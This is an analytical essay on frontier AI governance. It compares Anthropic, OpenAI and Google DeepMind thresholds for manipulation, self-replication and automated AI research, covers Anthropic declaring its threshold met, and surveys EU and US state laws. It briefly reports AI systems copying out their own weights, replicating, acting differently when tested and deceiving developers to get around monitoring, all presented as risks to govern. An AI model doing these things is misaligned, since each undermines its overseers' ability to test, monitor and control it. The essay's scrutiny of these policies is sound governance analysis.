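Kapoor and colleagues expect highly capable models to remain widely available, so they don't want society to depend on keeping models out of the wrong hands. They want *resilience*, society's ability to withstand and recover from attacks, to become central, and they call it the most neglected defence. For example, a hospital could keep backups that an intruder can't reach, and a bank could confirm large payments by a second route. These measures work whether the attacker stole a model, downloaded one or waited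 three months. They would also help if a developer's own model caused the harm.

Another essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute, on whether AI risks require extraordinary government intervention, argues for resilience over restrictions on what companies may release, but acknowledges that governments have been reluctant to invest in resilience. Building it, for example by replacing old hospital computers or expanding vaccine production, also takes years, while a closed model's lead over open ones lasts months. Keeping weights secure would give society some of the time it needs, so the two approaches are less opposed than their supporters sometimes suggest.

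Resilience is less useful against a system that keeps getting stronger, because defences built for this year's attacks may fail against next year's. How far a society can rely on resilience therefore depends on whether AI progress becomes self-reinforcing. Kapoor and colleagues see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and its performance on open-ended ones, so they have some reason to expect more time than Barnett does.

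### The danger of too much secrecy

Strict security has dangers of its own. If a company's lead in AI became self-reinforcing and nobody could steal or copy its system, the few people in charge of the system could gain power over everyone else. They would already have access, and the company's security would protect their copy from interference. A theft could reduce this concentration of power, but it would reward whoever was most willing to steal.

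Barnett, who favours much tighter control of AI, also expects AI companies to gain political influence and warns that they may use their systems to sway public opinion. He cites one documented case of an AI company apparently funding an AI-generated news site meant to discredit critics. A company with a model far more persuasive than anyone else's would have an advantage in any debate about whether it should be allowed to keep that model.

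Secrecy also hides faults. OpenAI connected its agents with the Hugging Face break-in only after Hugging Face had announced it, which shows that outsiders can find things the developer has missed. Clem Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, told Axios that the incident proved that "AI safety won't be solved by any single company working in secret". One incident can't prove so general a claim, and Delangue's business depends on open models.

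A developer can keep its weights secure and still be open about how the model behaves. Outside investigators need access to staff, records and the running model, but they rarely need their own copy of the weights. *AI Security Priorities* suggests that hardware that protects the weights could also help other countries verify a developer's promises about where and how a model runs. Developers can still use security as an excuse to withhold too much, because they decide which information counts as sensitive. Anthropic's redactions to METR's assessment, for instance, left the public unable to check how close the company was to a self-reinforcing lead.

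## Thresholds and rules for the three abilities

A developer that decides what outsiders may learn about its models usually also decides when a model is dangerous enough to need stronger safeguards. The leading companies have written policies for making that decision, and governments have begun to turn parts of them into law.

### How a threshold works

With a *capability threshold*, a developer describes an ability, tests its models for it, and commits to certain safeguards once a model has it. One of Anthropic's thresholds, for example, covers models that could significantly help someone with an undergraduate science degree to make chemical or biological weapons. Its safeguards include protection against theft of the model's weights and filters that block dangerous answers.

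Safeguards against weapons advice may only need to be ready when the model is released. That can be too late for a model that copies itself or speeds up research, because it could do either inside the company. Both levels in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* therefore matter here. A model at the "High" level must have safeguards before release, and a model at the "Critical" level must also have them during development.

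### What three companies' policies cover

The table uses Anthropic's policy from July 2026, OpenAI's from April 2025 with its May 2026 supplement, and Google DeepMind's from September 2025, updated to include the security level it raised in April 2026.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manipulation | No separate threshold; a tendency to manipulate counts as evidence under a threshold for misaligned systems | Not in the main policy since 2025; a risk tier in the 2026 supplement | A threshold for models that can substantially change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings and so cause severe harm |
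| Autonomous replication | No separate threshold since 2024 | Under study, with no fixed safeguards; the supplement has a tier for loss of control | No separate threshold; a related one covers models able to undermine human control |
| Speeding up AI research | Models could replace all its researchers, or AI doubles the pace of progress | High: like giving every researcher a skilled engineer as an assistant. Critical: fully automated research, or progress at five times the 2024 pace for months | AI progress speeds up substantially, or a model can do the work of any Google team improving AI |
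| Security of weights | Recommends roughly RAND's SL4 to the whole industry for the most dangerous abilities, but doesn't promise it alone | Security controls required at High; no published standard for Critical | Level 2+ for misuse; Levels 3 and 4 for the two research thresholds |

OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion as a risk in 2025. Its first framework, from December 2023, had tracked it as one of four main risks, and would have rated a model Critical if it could convince almost anyone to act on a belief against their own interests. The Decoder reports that the April 2025 version tracks a risk only if it meets five criteria, and OpenAI decided that persuasion did not. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, Mowshowitz accepts that parts of the problem need a response from society, but doesn't think this excuses the developer.

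Google DeepMind added its manipulation threshold five months later. OpenAI brought the category back in May 2026, when its *Frontier Governance Framework* included a risk tier for harmful manipulation. OpenAI published that document to show how its practices fit California's law and the European Union's code of practice, which lists manipulation as a risk.

The persuasion experiments give OpenAI's 2025 decision some support, because the opinion shifts they measured were modest and mostly faded. But the old Critical level described a much greater ability than any experiment has found. That was a reason to keep the threshold and report that models were far below it.

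All three companies have also downgraded replication. Anthropic's original policy required stronger safeguards for a model that could replicate. In October 2024 Anthropic turned this threshold into a "checkpoint" because it no longer thought the abilities it had described justified those safeguards. Reaching the checkpoint only prompted more testing and faster preparation. The first edition of Google's framework, from May 2024, had a threshold for models that could acquire resources and run copies of themselves on rented hardware, but Google dropped it from the next edition. OpenAI's 2023 framework rated the ability to survive and replicate "in the wild" as Critical. In 2025 OpenAI moved replication to a list of research categories, alongside the ability to hide capabilities or evade safeguards.

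Within about a year of OpenAI's change, the top success rate in Palisade's replication test rose from about 5% to 81%. Anthropic is right that a weak model able to copy itself is not a catastrophe, but that is a reason to set the threshold higher, for instance at copies that survive while defenders hunt for them, rather than to have none.

### Anthropic meets its own threshold

Anthropic's threshold for automated research can be met in two ways. One is that its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. The other is that AI progress becomes twice as fast as Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI, and twice as fast as the best sustained pace it has seen without such help. Automation has to be a plausible cause of much of the doubling, and the trend has to point to further acceleration.

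Doubling the pace of progress means making two years' progress in one. In the policy's example, compute and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a normal year, so effective compute grows 9-fold. At double the pace, it would grow 81-fold (9 × 9) in a year.

At that pace, a developer gets much less warning. Anthropic once aimed to leave a sixfold margin in effective compute between its tests and a threshold. If effective compute rises 9-fold a year, that margin lasts about ten months (log 6 ÷ log 9 = 0.82 years). If it rises 81-fold, the margin lasts about five months. Anthropic gave up the fixed margin in 2024, saying the science of testing was too immature to support a precise figure.

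Anthropic announced in its IPO filing that it had met the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares three versions of the filing. On 26 October, Anthropic warned that it might notice a significant acceleration only after it had happened. On 2 November, it added that this had already happened. On 10 November, it declared the threshold met, based on a forecast and its overall pace rather than observations of its current models.

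In a safety report published one day earlier, Anthropic had said, with some uncertainty, that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not appear to meet the threshold. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, because one is about a single model and the other is about where the company's research is heading.

Acting on a forecast makes sense here because by the time benchmark scores show an acceleration, the research behind it is already finished. But outsiders can't examine a forecast they can't see. Zinner notes that the filing doesn't give a date, quantify the expected speed-up or name the models that would cause it. METR saw some of Anthropic's forecasts but could not describe them because of the company's redactions.

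Meeting the threshold brought fewer new duties than one might expect. The policy commits Anthropic to five things:

- research projects on defending against the best-resourced attackers;
- central records of critical AI development, searched by AI;
- systematic tests of Claude's behaviour, including studies of its inner workings;
- an internal team better at defeating the company's safeguards than the outsiders it pays to find flaws;
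- public reports on all of this, with outside review.

The security projects were under way long before November, since Anthropic (2026) had announced their launch in April. The policy doesn't require SL4 or a pause, and it requires a delay only in certain cases, such as when Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a comparable model, or that every competitor that will soon have one has strong safeguards that Anthropic has yet to match. The policy's firmest requirement, a full outside review of any heavily redacted risk report, applies only if the report covers a model that has crossed the threshold, and Anthropic doesn't think its newest model has.

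Anthropic's chief executive announced the more noticeable measures on 30 November in an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), which presents them as voluntary steps towards legislation he wants. Anthropic delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to secure its weights and improve its alignment, according to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026). It also paused the general release of new advanced models, according to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026). Six weeks is a substantial delay, almost half of the 93 days by which the best open-weight model trailed the best closed one in early December.

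Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research on improving later models. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, calls this hopelessly inadequate. He calculates that if six more generations of models led to a loss of control, the waits would add up to only 84 days. Amodei proposes a law setting the wait at 60 to 90 days, but Anthropic hasn't adopted a wait that long on its own.

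How much a wait slows development depends on how long each generation takes. If a company produces a new leading model every 90 days and would otherwise put it to work at once, a 14-day wait lengthens the cycle by 16%, and a wait of 60 to 90 days lengthens it by 67–100%. The real slowdown would be smaller, because the previous model could continue the research during the wait. A 14-day wait is better seen as a way to test the procedure than as a way to slow development.

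### What the law requires

| Law | Applies from | Who is covered | Main duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, ban on manipulation | February 2025 | Anyone who supplies or uses such a system in the EU | Don't do it |
| EU AI Act, most capable models | August 2025 | Developers of models presumed to pose systemic risk, generally those trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations | Assess and reduce risks, report serious incidents, secure the model |
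| California, SB 53 | January 2026 | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations; most duties apply above $500 million in annual revenue | Publish a safety framework and follow it, report incidents |
| New York, RAISE Act | January 2027 | Large developers with over $500 million in annual revenue | Publish a safety framework, report incidents within 72 hours |
| Illinois, SB 315 | January 2027 | Large frontier developers | Similar duties, plus annual independent audits from 2028 |

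The European ban covers AI that uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. It applies if the system seriously impairs people's ability to make an informed decision, leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and causes or is likely to cause significant harm. A related ban covers exploiting people's age, disability or poverty. The supplier need not intend to change people's behaviour, as long as the techniques have that effect. But the ban doesn't cover most of what the experiments measured, because it requires significant harm. For example, a chatbot that used false urgency to get someone to sign a petition would probably not break this rule.

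The EU's code of practice of July 2025 sets out the Act's requirements for the most capable models in more detail. Signing it is voluntary, but gives a developer a recognised way to show that it complies with the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, but Meta refused. Every signatory has to assess four risks, including loss of control and harmful manipulation. *Loss of control* means that people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. *Harmful manipulation* means distorting the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or of people who make high-stakes decisions. Automated AI research is not one of the four, although the Act's preamble mentions models that copy themselves or train other models.

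SB 53 mainly requires disclosure. A large developer writes its own framework, and the state can fine the developer up to $1 million for violating it. This makes voluntary promises enforceable, but it also gives companies a reason to promise less. Anthropic handles SB 53 in a separate compliance document, and OpenAI wrote its supplement for a similar purpose, so a company's most ambitious policy may not be the one a court would enforce.

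Only the EU Act directly requires developers to secure their models, and it doesn't define the "adequate" level of protection it requires. California requires large developers to publish how they protect unreleased weights and to follow what they publish, but the developers choose the measures. New York and Illinois also rely on published frameworks. None of these laws specifies a standard like SL3 or SL4.

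The European code and SB 53 also differ on when a theft must be reported. Signatories of the code have five days to report a serious security breach, including one in which a model copies out its own weights. Under SB 53, a theft of weights must be reported only if it leads to death or injury, so a Californian company might not have to tell the state that a spy agency had stolen a leading model. The law can require a company to report a model that deceives it to get around monitoring even if nobody is hurt, provided the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

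The audits that Illinois law requires address the lack of outside checks. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (Morrison Foerster, 2026), a law firm's summary, describes the law as the first in any American state to require them. The audits start more than a year after Anthropic said it had met its threshold.

The United States has no comparable federal law. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that six AI companies signed a voluntary White House accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight in September 2026. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up the accord's terms as an instruction to the companies to press ahead and police themselves.

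By contrast, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, introduced that month by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, would outlaw superintelligent AI and any system with certain "precursor" traits, and pause advanced AI development. *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI...* (Reason, 2026) objects that the bill would cover systems already in use. Amodei considers stopping development infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. Enforcing a ban based on traits would also require testing for them, which would raise the same measurement problems as the companies' thresholds.

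### Where thresholds fail

A test can show that a model is safely below a threshold only while the model still fails it. Once models pass nearly all the tests, the developer has to rely on judgement. Anthropic reached this point in February 2026, when it wrote that ruling out its threshold for automating entry-level AI research was becoming difficult and required "assessments that are more subjective than we would like".

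Tests that models fail can still be misleading. In 2024, Anthropic reviewed its first year of testing and found that some tests had left out basic techniques, such as letting a model try several times and keeping the best answer. Models may also behave differently when they detect signs of a test, which matters most for thresholds that depend on propensity.

The thresholds can also change. Two weeks after its February statement, Anthropic replaced its policy. The new version drops the threshold for entry-level research and moves the safety argument attached to it to a threshold for misaligned systems. The old policy allowed the company to deploy or store a model only if the model was well below the thresholds or the required safeguards were in place. The new one allows it to go ahead if competitors do. In an earlier, smaller change on 14 May 2025, Anthropic removed sophisticated insiders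 from the list of attackers its next security standard had to stop, eight days before announcing that the standard was in effect. It argued that the few employees able to steal a model added little to the risk of weapons misuse.

Critiques of the 2026 rewrite, such as *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, say that many observers now think Anthropic broke its word. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an insider's personal account, argues that the policy always allowed revision but acknowledges that people could easily have thought Anthropic was binding itself. Both points are fair. A promise that its maker can revise is still useful, because revising it is public and embarrassing, but it is unreliable when keeping it becomes difficult.

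Developers also decide for themselves whether their safety measures are adequate. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy decide whether a risk assessment is good enough. The board and the company's trust have to approve that decision only if it relies heavily on the argument that rivals' models are dangerous anyway. According to *OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*, self-improvement was the only tracked risk without an outside evaluator in OpenAI's report on GPT-5.5, and the company never defines which safeguards would be good enough at the Critical level. Under its 2025 framework, OpenAI has to halt development at that level until it has specified those safeguards, so it sets its own conditions for resuming.

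After the attack on Hugging Face, the public couldn't tell from OpenAI's published definition whether the attack counted as Critical. OpenAI had been treating its newest model, GPT-5.6, as High for hacking. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network told Fortune (2026) that if the attack didn't count as Critical, OpenAI had to explain how the threshold worked. Fortune also reported the view that Critical might require a more serious kind of vulnerability. In a later assessment, OpenAI said it could no longer rule out Critical hacking ability.

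### Why developers want flexibility

The developers have good reasons not to fix every detail in advance, since a company held to the tests it wrote in 2023 would now be measuring the wrong things. Anthropic found that testing every three months pushed its staff to run tests often instead of improving them. Its most accurate tests changed too quickly for the board to approve them beforehand, and the company came to see fixed lists of security controls as too rigid for abilities nobody had yet observed.

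Competition is the more contentious reason. Anthropic won't commit to taking the most demanding measures alone. *OpenAI may ‘adjust’ its safeguards if rivals release ‘high-risk’ AI* (2025) reports that OpenAI's policy lets it adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. But if every company may relax its safeguards when another does, the least careful company can still lower the standard for all of them.

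The need to update tests doesn't justify letting a company give the answer when it benefits from a lenient one. Anthropic largely concedes this. Its policy says its recommendations would probably work best if third parties decided which developers must argue that their systems are safe, and whether those arguments are good enough.
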